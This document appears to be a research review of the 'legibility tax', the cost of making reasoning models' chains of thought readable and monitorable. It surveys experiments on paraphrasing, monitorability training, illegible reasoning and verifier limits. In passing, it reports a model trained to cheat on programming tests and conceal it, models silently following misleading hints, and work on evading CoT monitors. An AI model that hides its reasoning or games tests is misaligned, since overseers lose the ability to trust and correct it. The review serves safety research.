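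This is the most direct evidence that a strong model's wording could be replaced at little cost. But the original chains of thought already looked like ordinary human working, so the experiment doesn't show the cost of making illegible reasoning legible. Both copies also learned by imitating finished reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether a model that had to use plain wording throughout reinforcement learning would discover fewer useful methods.

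Readers also objected that Claude 3.5 Sonnet might preserve a hidden code because it belongs to the same family as the model whose reasoning it paraphrased. The author thought this very unlikely but agreed that other paraphrasers would be worth trying. Readers also suggested that the model may have had little reason to develop a code, since the tests didn't require it to be brief. The author replied that developers could control the length of the model's reasoning, but that all the samples came from a fairly generous length setting. The result may not hold for a model under strong pressure to save tokens.

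Some variants reduced performance more. Paraphrasing each chain of thought in separate chunks, which made the style less consistent, gave slightly worse results. In an exploratory test, another model paraphrased the reasoning while the original model was still writing it, and performance fell. That drop may come partly from the chunking, or from the model having to continue from text unlike its own.

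### Rewarding informative reasoning

Developers also want monitorability, which is how well a monitor can tell some property of a model's behaviour from its text. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained models for this directly. For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. The reward for a chain of thought and its output is

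$$r = \frac{1}{L}\,\log\frac{p_{\text{own}}}{p_{\text{avg}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{own}}$ is the probability of the output after its own chain of thought, $p_{\text{avg}}$ is that output's average probability across all the chains of thought sampled for the prompt, and $L$ is the output's length in tokens. If $p_{\text{own}}$ is 0.9 and $p_{\text{avg}}$ is 0.3, the logarithm is log 3, or about 1.1. If the output is equally likely after any of the sampled chains of thought, the logarithm is zero, because the chain of thought gives no information about what the model will do.

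This formula uses the model itself as the reader, so a private code could earn reward as easily as plain English. To discourage such a code, Anwar and colleagues limited how far the model's outputs after a given chain of thought could shift from the original model's, which deters it from giving old words new meanings.

GPT-OSS-120B showed no clear loss of accuracy. With the looser of two limits, its score went from 50.4 to 49.6 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 77.9 to 80.8 percent on 60 AIME problems. Changes this small are probably noise. But its average chain of thought on GPQA-Diamond grew from 70.8 to 114.5 sentences with the looser limit, an increase of 62 percent, and by 14 percent with the tighter one. If the sentences stayed about the same length, these percentages are roughly the compute taxes that Leike's method would give. In the smaller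 GPT-OSS-20B, chains of thought about ethical judgements nearly doubled in length.

It is less clear how much the extra text improved monitorability. Anwar and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model, grade legibility and coverage from 0 to 4, and they report an improvement. But they give the original model a combined score of 3.79 on GPQA-Diamond, while a separate table gives the trained models lower scores of 3.64 and 3.66. The two sets of scores probably come from different gradings, because other entries in that table are also too low to match the gains in the main text. In any case, a model that starts at 3.79 out of 4 has little room to improve. The experiment measures the legibility tax for making readable reasoning somewhat more informative, which may be much lower than the tax for repairing unreadable reasoning.

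The comparison also lacks a version of GPT-OSS-120B that received the same amount of further training for correctness alone. In the study by Sivakumaran and colleagues, an apparent gain became a tax when measured against such a control.

Anwar and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, which cut its median chain of thought from 681 tokens to 230 in a separate test on GPQA questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the monitorability score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 and accuracy fell by 6 points. Accuracy on AIME fell by 19 points. Training this shortened model for monitorability then recovered 56 percent of the lost monitorability score on GPQA-Diamond while keeping 80 percent of the token savings, and accuracy rose slightly. Legibility and accuracy moved together, presumably because both suffer when a model leaves out steps. A developer may therefore find that legible reasoning does not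 reduce accuracy but makes it harder to keep the model cheap to run.

In another of the paper's experiments, Anwar and colleagues first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to cheat on the tests for programming problems and conceal it. Monitorability training then raised its share of correct solutions from 11.2 to 48.6 percent. Most of that gain came from undoing the damage done by the first training, so it is not evidence of a large negative tax.

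OpenAI has also reported that a smaller model reasoning for longer can be easier to monitor than a larger model of similar capability, but uses more compute. OpenAI calls this extra compute a monitorability tax.

### How legible models happen to be

The best-known observational study, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025), tested 14 models on GPQA-Diamond. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, QwQ, a large Qwen3 model and six Claude models. An AI judge graded their chains of thought for what Roytburg and colleagues describe as text without meaning. All four non-Claude reasoning models sometimes wrote illegible passages, with nonsensical phrases, random words and stray foreign characters. These passages were more common later in a chain of thought and on harder questions. The final answers were always legible, so checking only the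 answers would have missed the problem.

The average scores also show how little a language reward can improve legibility. On Jose's scale, where higher means less legible, DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 4.59. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with both the language reward and readable examples, scored only slightly better, at 4.30. Some researchers who have read many of DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought find them mostly readable and distrust the judge's score. If they are right, this comparison is weak evidence.

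Jose ran two further tests of whether QwQ needs its illegible text. In the first, Jose cut each chain of thought where it first became illegible and made the model answer from the legible part. Accuracy fell by 53 percent according to the study's abstract, while Jose has elsewhere described a 36 percent increase in incorrect answers. The figures would agree if QwQ originally got about 68 percent of the questions right and then lost 36 percentage points, which is 53 percent of 68. In the second test, Jose collected 100 answers to every question and checked whether the less legible attempts at a question were more often correct. The average correlation was 0.061, close to zero.

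These results are compatible because the tests measure different things. The removal test shows that an attempt does worse when it loses its second half. The repeated-sampling test shows that attempts with more illegible text do about as well as attempts with less. These findings would both be true if illegible and legible reasoning were equally good ways to reach an answer, since cutting off either kind halfway would still hurt the attempt.

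Neither test measures a legibility tax. The removal test deletes everything after the cut, including any legible sentences that follow, and leaves the model with less reasoning. Cutting a fully legible chain of thought at the same point would also lower accuracy, but the test doesn't measure that drop for comparison. Sullivan and Koller cite the result as a sign that the strange text is useful to the model, which may be true, but the lost accuracy could come largely from stopping early.

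The repeated-sampling test has the opposite weakness. If illegible text helps but appears mainly when an attempt is already going badly, the two effects could cancel out and leave a correlation near zero. The correlation was also positive for some questions and negative for others, so the average may hide real effects in both directions. Still, if illegible reasoning were much more powerful than plain language, some advantage would probably have shown up across 100 attempts per question, so the result is modest evidence that the tax is small.

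Jose's findings on model size are hard to use for prediction. Jose reports in the abstract that larger models tend to be less legible within the same training approach, but has also described illegibility as mostly unrelated to size. Both can be true, because the first finding compares similar models and the second compares all of them. But with only 14 models, each group is very small, and the models' training differed in other ways. For example, the smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 were trained to imitate it.

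Jose makes a version of the argument that the legibility tax must be small because the Claude models perform very well and reason legibly, but adds that they may have had less reinforcement learning on long reasoning, since they gain less from reasoning at length than other models do. Training may also have affected their legibility. Anthropic accidentally let its training rewards depend on chains of thought several times, as the title of Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* indicates. That could have made the reasoning more readable, or only made it look better. Without a Claude model that never had such training, nobody can say how much legibility reduced performance.

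### Meaningless text or unfamiliar shorthand

The size of the legibility tax depends partly on whether the strange passages in a model's reasoning help it think. OpenAI's o3 model has written phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". If such words do nothing, a developer could remove them without losing accuracy and save tokens. If they are a shorthand that helps the model think, removing them would lower accuracy.

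Meaningless text could arise because reinforcement learning rewards whole attempts. When an attempt succeeds, training makes all of its words more likely, including any that did not contribute to the success. The repetition in o3's reasoning fits this account, since a useful code would rarely use the same word twice in a row. Researchers who examined earlier versions of o3 report that most of the repetition appeared during later safety training, after the model had learned to solve hard problems.

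But the earlier versions also departed from ordinary English. Words had taken on new meanings, which a reader could sometimes work out by comparing many examples. "Watchers", for instance, often meant the people overseeing the model. Such text is unfamiliar but still meaningful, so a monitor with enough examples might learn to read it.

Unfamiliar text does not always use fewer tokens. In some logic puzzles, DeepSeek-V3.2 shortens "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs", even though each full word is one token and each abbreviation is two. One passage took 92 tokens with the abbreviations and 89 with the words written out. The model also makes mistakes in Chinese that are typical of phonetic typing, such as choosing the wrong character with the same sound. It was probably imitating people's hurried notes, in which case plain wording would reduce efficiency very little.

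Sullivan and Koller trained the same model several times on the same data, and each run developed its own unusual language. Many ways of writing therefore seem to work about equally well, and ordinary English may be one of them. If one new way of writing were clearly best for solving the problems, the runs should have moved toward it. The variation is also a problem for oversight, because even a model trained on the same tasks might be unable to read another's reasoning.

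The evidence so far suggests that some text does nothing and some carries meaning inefficiently. A decisive test would train two copies of a strong model by reinforcement learning, require only one to reason in plain language, and give both the same token budget. Nobody has published that comparison for a frontier model.

### Published costs

The table lists the experiments that imposed some form of legibility on a reasoning model. A negative cost means accuracy rose. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, including those in studies published in 2026. No developer has published a legibility tax for a frontier model released in 2026.

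| Study | Constraint | Verifier | Cost | Unit | Model and release date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Reason only in Chinese | Filter on tokens | 5.6 on MATH500; negative on college entrance problems | Percentage points | QwQ-32B-Preview, November 2024 |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Reason in the target language | Count of words in that language | Slight on coding, none clear on mathematics; no figure given | Benchmark performance | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, January 2025 |
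| *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* | Imitate paraphrased reasoning | None; Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the paraphrases | About 1.4, inferred from the author's upper limit | Percentage points on MATH | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early version), February 2025 |
| Sivakumaran and colleagues | Write reasoning that other models can continue | Other language models | 2.6 | Percentage points on logic puzzles | Qwen3-14B, April 2025 |
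| *Magistral* | Use one language for problem, reasoning and answer | Language classifier | Described as none; no comparison given | Not stated | Magistral Medium, June 2025 |
| Anwar and colleagues | Write reasoning that predicts the output | The model itself in training; GPT-5.6-Luna in testing | Between −2.9 and 0.8 in accuracy; 14 to 62 percent more text on GPQA-Diamond | Percentage points; sentences | GPT-OSS-120B, August 2025 |

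## Whether task difficulty explains the size of the tax

The published costs come from problems as different as grade-school arithmetic and graduate-level science, and from models that ranged from weak to nearly perfect on them. Much of the variation might simply reflect how hard the problems were for the model attempting them. The argument goes:

1. The legibility tax depends on relative difficulty.
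2. A stronger model finds a fixed benchmark easier.
3. The tax measured on that benchmark therefore changes as models improve, even if nothing about their legibility has changed.

If task difficulty explains the size of the tax, a 20-point tax measured on one model would not apply to a model that gets nearly everything right. Stronger models clearly find a fixed benchmark easier, since scoring higher on benchmarks is much of what people mean by "stronger". How the tax depends on difficulty is less certain, and the answer depends partly on the units used to measure the tax.

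### What a 20-point loss becomes on an easier benchmark

In the grade-school experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, the unconstrained model reached 80 percent accuracy and the legible one 60 percent. Suppose a stronger model gets 95 percent of the same problems right without the requirement. Its legible accuracy depends on which feature of the original loss carries over:

| What stays constant | Value in the original result | Predicted legible accuracy | Predicted tax |
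|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 20 | 75 percent | 20 points |
| Ratio of legible to unconstrained accuracy | 0.75 | 71 percent | 24 points |
| Ratio of legible to unconstrained errors | 2 | 90 percent | 5 points |
| Log-odds lost | 0.98 | 88 percent | 7 points |

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Accuracy of 80 percent means odds of 4 to 1, and 60 percent means odds of 1.5 to 1, so the requirement divided the odds by about 2.67, a drop of 0.98 in their natural logarithm. At 95 percent accuracy the odds are 19 to 1, and dividing them by 2.67 gives 7.1 to 1, or 88 percent accuracy.

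A single result can't show which row is right, because all four fit it exactly, but some give implausible results at the extremes. With a constant ratio, a model that solved every grade-school problem would still fail a quarter of them when it had to be legible. With doubled errors, a model that was wrong 60 percent of the time would be wrong 120 percent of the time. The log-odds rule always gives an accuracy between 0 and 100 percent. It also matches a standard model in educational testing, in which the log-odds of a correct answer equal the test-taker's ability minus the question's difficulty. In the testing model, a legibility requirement acts like a fixed reduction in ability.

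This makes it possible to hold the requirement's effect constant and vary only the difficulty. If $p$ is the unconstrained accuracy and $k = 8/3$ is the number that divides the odds, the tax is

$$T(p) = p - \frac{p}{p + k(1-p)}$$

| Unconstrained accuracy | Legible accuracy | Tax in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 4 percent | 6 |
| 30 percent | 14 percent | 16 |
| 50 percent | 27 percent | 23 |
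| 62 percent | 38 percent | 24 |
| 80 percent | 60 percent | 20 |
| 90 percent | 77 percent | 13 |
| 98 percent | 95 percent | 3 |

The tax peaks at 24 points, when the two accuracies are equally far from 50 percent. It is smaller near the top of the scale, where the model has more ability than it needs, and near the bottom, where it has little accuracy to lose. This is an illustrative model, not a finding. If it were roughly right, the tax could change even though the effect of the requirement stayed the same. For a reasoning model that improved from 80 to 98 percent on a benchmark, the tax would fall from 20 points to 3. If its developer then switched to a harder benchmark, where it scored 62 percent, the tax would rise to 24.

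The tax in compute can be largest on very hard problems, even when the tax in points is small. Suppose again that attempts are independent and the verifier is perfect. If the legible model solves 60 percent of problems and the other model solves 80 percent, the legible model can close the gap by retrying the 40 percent it fails, which takes 40 percent more compute. At 95 percent against 98, the extra compute is about 5 percent. At 4 percent against 10, the legible model needs up to three attempts per problem, which almost triples its compute.

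The formula also assumes that every problem in a benchmark is equally hard for the model. A model could instead average 80 percent by almost always solving eight problems in ten and almost never solving the other two. The same reduction in ability would then barely lower the score, because few problems are close to the limit of what the model can solve. Two benchmarks with the same average score can therefore have very different taxes.

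The two grade-school experiments give a rough idea of how much of the difference between their taxes task difficulty might explain. Kim and Lee's unconstrained solver had an accuracy of 57 percent, for which the formula gives a tax of about 24 points, while their single legible model had a tax of 34.7. Their solver's lower accuracy would account for about 4 of the 15 points by which their tax exceeds the earlier one. The rest presumably comes from differences in models and training.

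### Costs at three levels of difficulty

A real test would run the same models under the same requirement on both easy and hard problems. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) came close in *When Models Reason in Your Language*. They gave six open-weight reasoning models 370 questions, each in 11 languages, drawn from MGSM (a multilingual set of grade-school problems), GPQA and AIME. In one condition, they told each model which language to think in. In the other, they also began the chain of thought with a sentence in that language saying the model would think in it. Adding this sentence raised the share of chains of thought in the requested language to between 80 and 99 percent.

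The table shows how much adding the sentence reduced each model's accuracy on the hardest and easiest benchmarks, along with the corresponding log-odds losses.

| Model | AIME, points | AIME, log-odds | MGSM, points | MGSM, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 2.1 | 0.60 | 6.8 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 9.1 | 0.84 | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 12.8 | 0.80 | 4.2 | 0.19 |
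| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 8.5 | 0.51 | −1.5 | −0.07 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 14.0 | 0.78 | 5.6 | 0.23 |
| Skywork-OR1, 32B | 15.2 | 0.66 | 3.5 | 0.18 |

In log-odds, all six models lost more on AIME, so the requirement was a bigger handicap on harder problems rather than a fixed reduction in ability. In percentage points, the smallest model lost less on AIME, but it solved only 4.8 percent of those problems to begin with and so had few points to lose.

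The choice of unit also affects whether the tax appears to shrink with capability. Qi and colleagues conclude that larger models lose less accuracy. On AIME, though, the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model lost four times as many points as the 1.5-billion-parameter one. Their conclusion holds for that pair if the loss is measured as a share of the original accuracy, since the small model lost 44 percent and the large one 33 percent.

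These numbers may partly reflect how often the models already followed the instruction, rather than difficulty alone. Without the added sentence, they followed it in 54 to 94 percent of cases on MGSM and 28 to 49 percent on AIME, so the sentence changed far fewer responses on the easy problems. For the larger Skywork model, it moved 62.9 percent of AIME responses into the requested language and lowered accuracy by 15.2 points, or about 24 points for every 100 responses that switched. On MGSM, it moved 15.5 percent and lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, or about 23 per 100. The loss per switched response was higher on AIME for three of the six models and higher on MGSM for the other three.

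This adjustment is crude because the sentence could also have harmed responses that were already in the right language. But it suggests that harder tasks raised the tax mainly by making models break the rule more often, rather than by making each correction more harmful.

Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, found a similar pattern on mathematics problems at four levels, from school exercises to top olympiad questions. They told models to reason in the language of the question. On Bengali questions, a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 reasoned in Bengali 97.9 percent of the time at the lowest level and 1.6 percent at the next. Its accuracy rose from 47.5 to 50.9 percent, even though the problems were harder. On Swahili questions, compliance fell from 89.9 to 1.9 percent and accuracy rose from 4.5 to 35.7 percent.

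These figures are levels of legibility rather than taxes, because the problems changed along with the language. The Swahili result still suggests a large tax on easy problems. If the model could solve 35.7 percent of the harder problems by reasoning in another language, it could perhaps have solved at least that share of the easier ones, which would put the tax on those at 31 points or more. But school exercises may depend more on understanding everyday wording, and the model may have had trouble reading the Swahili whatever language it reasoned in.

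Harder problems don't always make a model break the language rule. On English questions, the accuracy of Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small Microsoft model, fell from 94 to 14 percent across the four difficulty levels, but it kept reasoning in English almost every time. A larger Qwen3 model never reasoned in Arabic at any level. Difficulty seems to matter when the rule requires a language that the model doesn't use by default but can still reason in on easy problems. For English speakers reading the reasoning of models that use English by default, this kind of tax might stay close to zero however hard the problems become.

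The method of forcing may account for part of the measured loss here too. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) reports that a similar opening phrase lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on four of six benchmarks, by about 12 points on two of them, and notes that such a phrase can push a model off its more likely lines of reasoning. Qi and colleagues also trained their 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 100 or 250 examples in each of three languages. The training improved compliance but still lowered accuracy. Neither result shows whether forcing does more harm on harder problems.

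### When the model needs to write its reasoning down

One reason to expect a larger tax on hard problems is that models may depend more on their written reasoning there. If a model can solve a problem without writing anything, a developer can demand almost any wording without affecting the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how much the text matters by corrupting it:

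1. Take a problem that the model solved correctly in several written steps.
2. Change one step, for example by turning a 2 into a 7.
3. Delete everything after that step and make the model continue from there.

The written step mattered if the model follows the corrupted version to a wrong answer, but it didn't determine the outcome if the model still reaches the right one.

Google's Gemma-2-9B followed the error in 3.9 percent of cases on grade-school mathematics, 22.3 percent on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 40.9 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Its normal accuracy on the three was 86.5, 74.8 and 57.9 percent. The type of corruption differed between benchmarks, so Jia and Mu also made the same kind of numerical change to multistep arithmetic problems, where the model followed the error 64.5 percent of the time. Within MMLU, where every question has the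 same format, the rate ranged from 7.5 percent in high-school psychology to 53.7 percent in global facts.

The size of the effect on BIG-Bench Hard, the hardest benchmark, is uncertain. Two human annotators found a rate of 24 percent in a random sample, compared with 44 percent from the automatic labels. The difference arose mostly because the software misread answers that were words or letters. The annotators found 15 percent on MMLU and none on grade-school problems, so the order of the benchmarks stayed the same.

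The pattern was much weaker in the one reasoning model Jia and Mu tested, a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. It followed planted errors in only 5.1 percent of grade-school cases, 2.7 percent on MMLU and 16.8 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, although it was less accurate than Gemma on all three. Jia and Mu suggest that reinforcement learning taught it to check its own work. A model that catches a planted error may still need the rest of its reasoning, so a low rate doesn't mean the text was unnecessary. For reasoning models, this test may measure error correction more than dependence on the text.

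A model can also need to write out its reasoning without needing a particular wording. In Anthropic's paraphrasing experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed the steps but apparently not its own phrasing of them. Dependence on written reasoning may therefore be necessary for a large tax on the chain of thought, but it isn't sufficient.

A model's dependence on written reasoning can help a monitor. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) studied tasks that a model cannot do without such reasoning. On these tasks, the model has to write out the important steps, where a monitor can see them. On an easy task, the model can work out the answer internally and write something unrelated.

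### More informative but harder to read

Difficulty may therefore have opposite effects on two parts of legibility. As tasks get harder, the model has to put more of its work into words, so the text becomes more informative. But the same text may also become harder to follow, as Jose's results on harder questions suggest.

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, examined the second effect with a program that could check every step. They trained very small models, with 124 million parameters, on synthetic word problems that took up to 15 operations to solve, and showed them only valid solutions. They then tested the models on longer problems:

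| Operations needed | Answers correct | Correct answers with an invalid solution |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8 percent | 0.5 percent |
| 20 | 83.3 percent | 7.5 percent |
| 23 | 58.0 percent | 31.6 percent |

Just over half of the invalid solutions at 23 operations had correct arithmetic and no undefined symbols. They used the wrong quantity in a step, which a reader could notice only by going back to the problem. The longer problems were also unlike anything in training, so these results don't separate the effect of difficulty from that of unfamiliarity. A larger model trained on 23-step problems might have no trouble with them.

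In another experiment, which comes closer to measuring a tax, Puduppully and colleagues trained some models on solutions whose opening sentences they had randomly scrambled. With about a fifth of the text scrambled, the model got 60.1 percent of the 23-operation problems right, compared with 58.0 percent for the model trained on clean text. None of the solutions from the model trained on scrambled text passed the checker. With more scrambling, accuracy fell well below that of the clean model. Training on readable text therefore lowered accuracy by at most about 2 points and usually raised it. But the researchers imposed the scrambling, whereas reinforcement learning would keep unreadable text that happened to be useful, so this result doesn't rule out a larger tax in a reasoning model.

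Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, studied task difficulty in both training and testing. They further trained two small reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-4B, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. To measure monitorability, they added misleading hints to questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a certain wrong answer. A separate model read the reasoning and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. The score is roughly the share of influenced answers that this monitor caught, multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly identified.

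Both models scored lower on large logic puzzles than on small ones, and lower on GPQA than on easier science questions. Xiong and colleagues suggest that when a problem is too hard to solve, the model falls back on the hint without clearly saying so.

The training comparison used mathematics problems sorted by how often the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved them in 16 attempts. After 400 steps of training on easy problems, the model's average monitorability was 0.39, compared with 0.36 after training on a medium mixture and 0.21 after training on hard problems. On mathematics tests alone, the scores were 0.45, 0.41 and 0.06, respectively.

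The model trained on hard problems may have scored low because its training mostly failed. It seldom found a correct answer, so it seldom received a reward, and it became much less capable than the other models. A stronger model would solve many of the same problems and might end up as monitorable as the small model trained on easy ones. Difficulty relative to the model's ability therefore matters here too, but we can't tell from one small model how the result would change with scale.

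Monitorability was only weakly related to capability, and the direction of the relationship varied. In the smaller model, monitorability tended to rise with performance on mathematics but to fall as performance rose in several other domains. In the larger model, the two moved in opposite directions on mathematics and together on coding. Training data had a more consistent effect. The highest monitorability scores came from runs that included exercises in following precise instructions, and a final stage of these exercises raised the smaller model's peak score from 0.42 to 0.57.

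Most of the improvement came early. Depending on the training data, scores rose by 0.06 to 0.17 in the first 300 steps, then changed by between −0.04 and 0.09 over the next 500. Part of this flattening comes from how Xiong and colleagues calculated the gains. They took the best score from the early period and counted only later gains beyond it, so random variation would inflate the early gain and shrink the late one. Still, a forecaster who extended the early rise would have predicted far too much improvement.

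All of these scores measure legibility, not how much accuracy a model would lose to become more legible. A model that scores 0.21 might reach 0.39 after slightly different training without losing any accuracy, or it might lose a lot.

The results on hard puzzles and the claim that necessary reasoning is easier to monitor can both be true, though they seem to conflict. A misleading hint lets the model answer a hard puzzle without solving it. The model is more likely to use the hint when the puzzle is harder, and it can then copy the answer and write any reasoning alongside it. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues were interested in tasks without such a shortcut.

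For the legibility tax, this suggests separating two requirements. Requiring a model to include its important steps may add little to the tax on hard tasks, because the model has to write those steps anyway. Requiring each step to be easy to follow may add more, if models tend to drift from plain language on hard tasks. The evidence for this second claim is weaker, since it consists mostly of observations that models write less readable text on hard tasks.

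### Difficulty or the capability gap

Problems that are harder for the prover are usually harder for the verifier too. A tax that rises with difficulty might therefore reflect the verifier's difficulty rather than the prover's, and most of the available data can't separate the two explanations.

This problem mostly doesn't affect the language experiments. Software that identifies the language of a chain of thought works about as well on an olympiad problem as on a grade-school one, so a weaker verifier can't explain the larger losses that Qi and colleagues found on AIME. The same is true of the program that Puduppully and colleagues used to check their synthetic problems. In both cases the change came from the model. But identifying a language is an easy check, and a person who has to follow the mathematics would find the AIME solutions much harder than grade-school ones.

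Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, varied difficulty and capability separately with 15 models, each of which solved problems and judged the others' solutions. As problems became harder, verifiers accepted fewer correct solutions but did not become consistently better or worse at rejecting wrong ones. Stronger solvers, by contrast, made mistakes that were harder to catch. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B.

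A plausible explanation for the first effect is that verifiers often work out their own answer for comparison, and on hard problems that answer is more often wrong. Zhou and colleagues found such mistakes in 39.1 percent of cases where a verifier rejected a correct solution to a hard problem.

The study measured how well verifiers judged ordinary solutions, not the tax from making those solutions easier to judge. But the results show that recognizing correct work and catching mistakes are separate problems for verifiers. Harder tasks are likely to raise the tax if a developer requires verifiers to accept the model's correct work. If the requirement is to catch its mistakes, the model's strength may matter more than the task's difficulty, so a tax measured on a weak model could be too low for a stronger one even if both find the problems equally hard.

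### Comparing models on different questions

The argument from difficulty also depends on comparing models on the same benchmark, but two models can take the same benchmark and be scored on different questions. This happens easily in tests that use hints, because researchers keep only the questions where the hint changes that model's answer often enough to show an influence.

When outside researchers ran such hint tests on distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, few questions were eligible. The average share was 19 to 24 percent for AIME, 16 to 17 percent for GPQA and 3 to 5 percent for MATH. Which questions were eligible also changed when the researchers resampled the models' answers. Of 500 MATH questions, only 2 were eligible in every resample for the smallest model, 4 for the middle one and 6 for the largest.

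The filter can make the tax appear to grow with capability even when capability has no effect on the tax for any given question. Suppose the tax is 4 points on easy questions and 20 on hard ones, for both a weak model and a strong model. The filter leaves the weak model with equal numbers of each, so its average tax is 12 points. The strong model ignores hints on easy questions, so the filter removes them and its average tax is 20 points.

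Xiong and colleagues also skipped questions on which the hint had no effect. A model is less likely to follow a wrong hint on a small puzzle that it can solve, so the small puzzles that remained were probably unusually hard for it. The small and large puzzles may therefore differ less in difficulty than their labels suggest. Jia and Mu also had to drop questions, because they could corrupt only solutions that began with a correct answer. This left 7,691 of 11,390 questions and removed a larger share of the hard ones than of the easy ones.

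One remedy is to compare models only on problems that all of them can sometimes solve. Zhou and colleagues measured how often each solver's correct solutions were accepted, but only on problems that every solver had answered correctly at least once in 64 attempts. This makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves out the problems that only the strongest models can solve, which matter most for a forecast.

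Qi and colleagues could keep all 370 questions because they compared each model's accuracy with and without the added sentence. The same design would work for plotting the tax against relative difficulty. Researchers would run every model on every question in both conditions, then group the questions by how often that model succeeds without the requirement. They would need separate attempts for grouping the questions and for measuring the tax. Otherwise, questions that the model got right by luck would look easy, and a chance drop in its accuracy on them would look like a legibility tax.

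## Whether the tax grows when tasks outstrip the verifier

A strong model can find a task easy and still write a solution that no available reader can check. If this happens more often as models take on larger work, the legibility tax could grow whatever happens to relative difficulty. The argument has four premises:

1. A legible solution has to fit the verifier's time and knowledge.
2. Verifiers improve more slowly than provers.
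3. Some valuable solutions have no version that fits.
4. The model must then give up the answer or spend more compute explaining it.

The OpenAI experiment with different verifier sizes can't settle the matter, because the prover and its problems stayed the same.

### Fitting a solution into a working day

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, since a verifier with eight hours to spare can't check a solution that takes twelve.

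Figures from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, indicate roughly how soon human readers could reach such a limit. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. On its largely software tasks, horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

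Suppose that checking a solution takes a quarter of the time a person would need to produce it. A 27-hour task then takes 6.75 hours to check, which fits into an eight-hour day, but a 54-hour task takes 13.5 hours, which doesn't. If the trend continued, models would go from 27-hour tasks to 54-hour tasks in 3.6 months.

More generally, let checking take a share $r$ of the solving time and let the reader have $b$ hours. Models then reach the reader's limit after

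$$t = 3.6 \times \log_2\frac{b}{27r}\ \text{months}$$

| Checking time as a share of solving time | Longest task an eight-hour reader can check | Months from November 2026 until models reach it |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 16 hours | Already passed |
| One quarter | 32 hours | 0.9 |
| One tenth | 80 hours | 5.6 |
| One hundredth | 800 hours | 17.6 |

Each halving of the checking time or doubling of the reader's hours delays the problem by only another 3.6 months. Beyond the limit, the tax could be very large. A model at its time horizon succeeds half the time by definition, so a developer who refused to use any solution that a reader couldn't check would lose 50 percentage points of accuracy on tasks of that length, which is more than any published experiment found.

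The table also somewhat understates the reader's work. If half of the model's 27-hour solutions are wrong, the reader has to check two on average to find a correct one, which takes 13.5 hours unless wrong solutions are quick to reject.

However, a developer can hire more readers. After two years of doubling, the horizon would be about 2,700 hours, and checking a task of that length would take 86 people a full day. That is still a quarter of the human labour that the model replaces, the same share as at 27 hours, so the cost of checking hasn't grown relative to the value of the work. But 86 readers can share a solution only if it divides into parts that can be judged separately, and they could all miss an error in how the parts fit together. Extra readers also don't help much if none of them knows the subject.

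The dates in the table are less certain than the arithmetic. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a program can score. Naam also argues that the length of the tasks that models could reliably complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. Slower growth would postpone the limit without removing it. A developer who only wants to know whether an answer is right may not need a human reader for tasks that a program can score.

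### Verifiers that improve too

Premise 2 is plausible for an unaided person, whose reading speed won't double every few months, but much less plausible for a person with software. A formal proof checker is the clearest exception, because it doesn't need to become more capable as the prover does.

The best-known checker belongs to Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel uses basic axioms of logic to check that a proof has no gaps. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to affect the others.

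In 2026, AI models produced some of the hardest proofs that Lean has checked. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which states roughly that a problem about satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is acceptable (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026). In November, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. The conjecture states that the shortest path along the edges between any two corners has a number of edges bounded by a polynomial in the number of sides and the dimension (Kalai, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, 2026). Both results passed Lean's checks.

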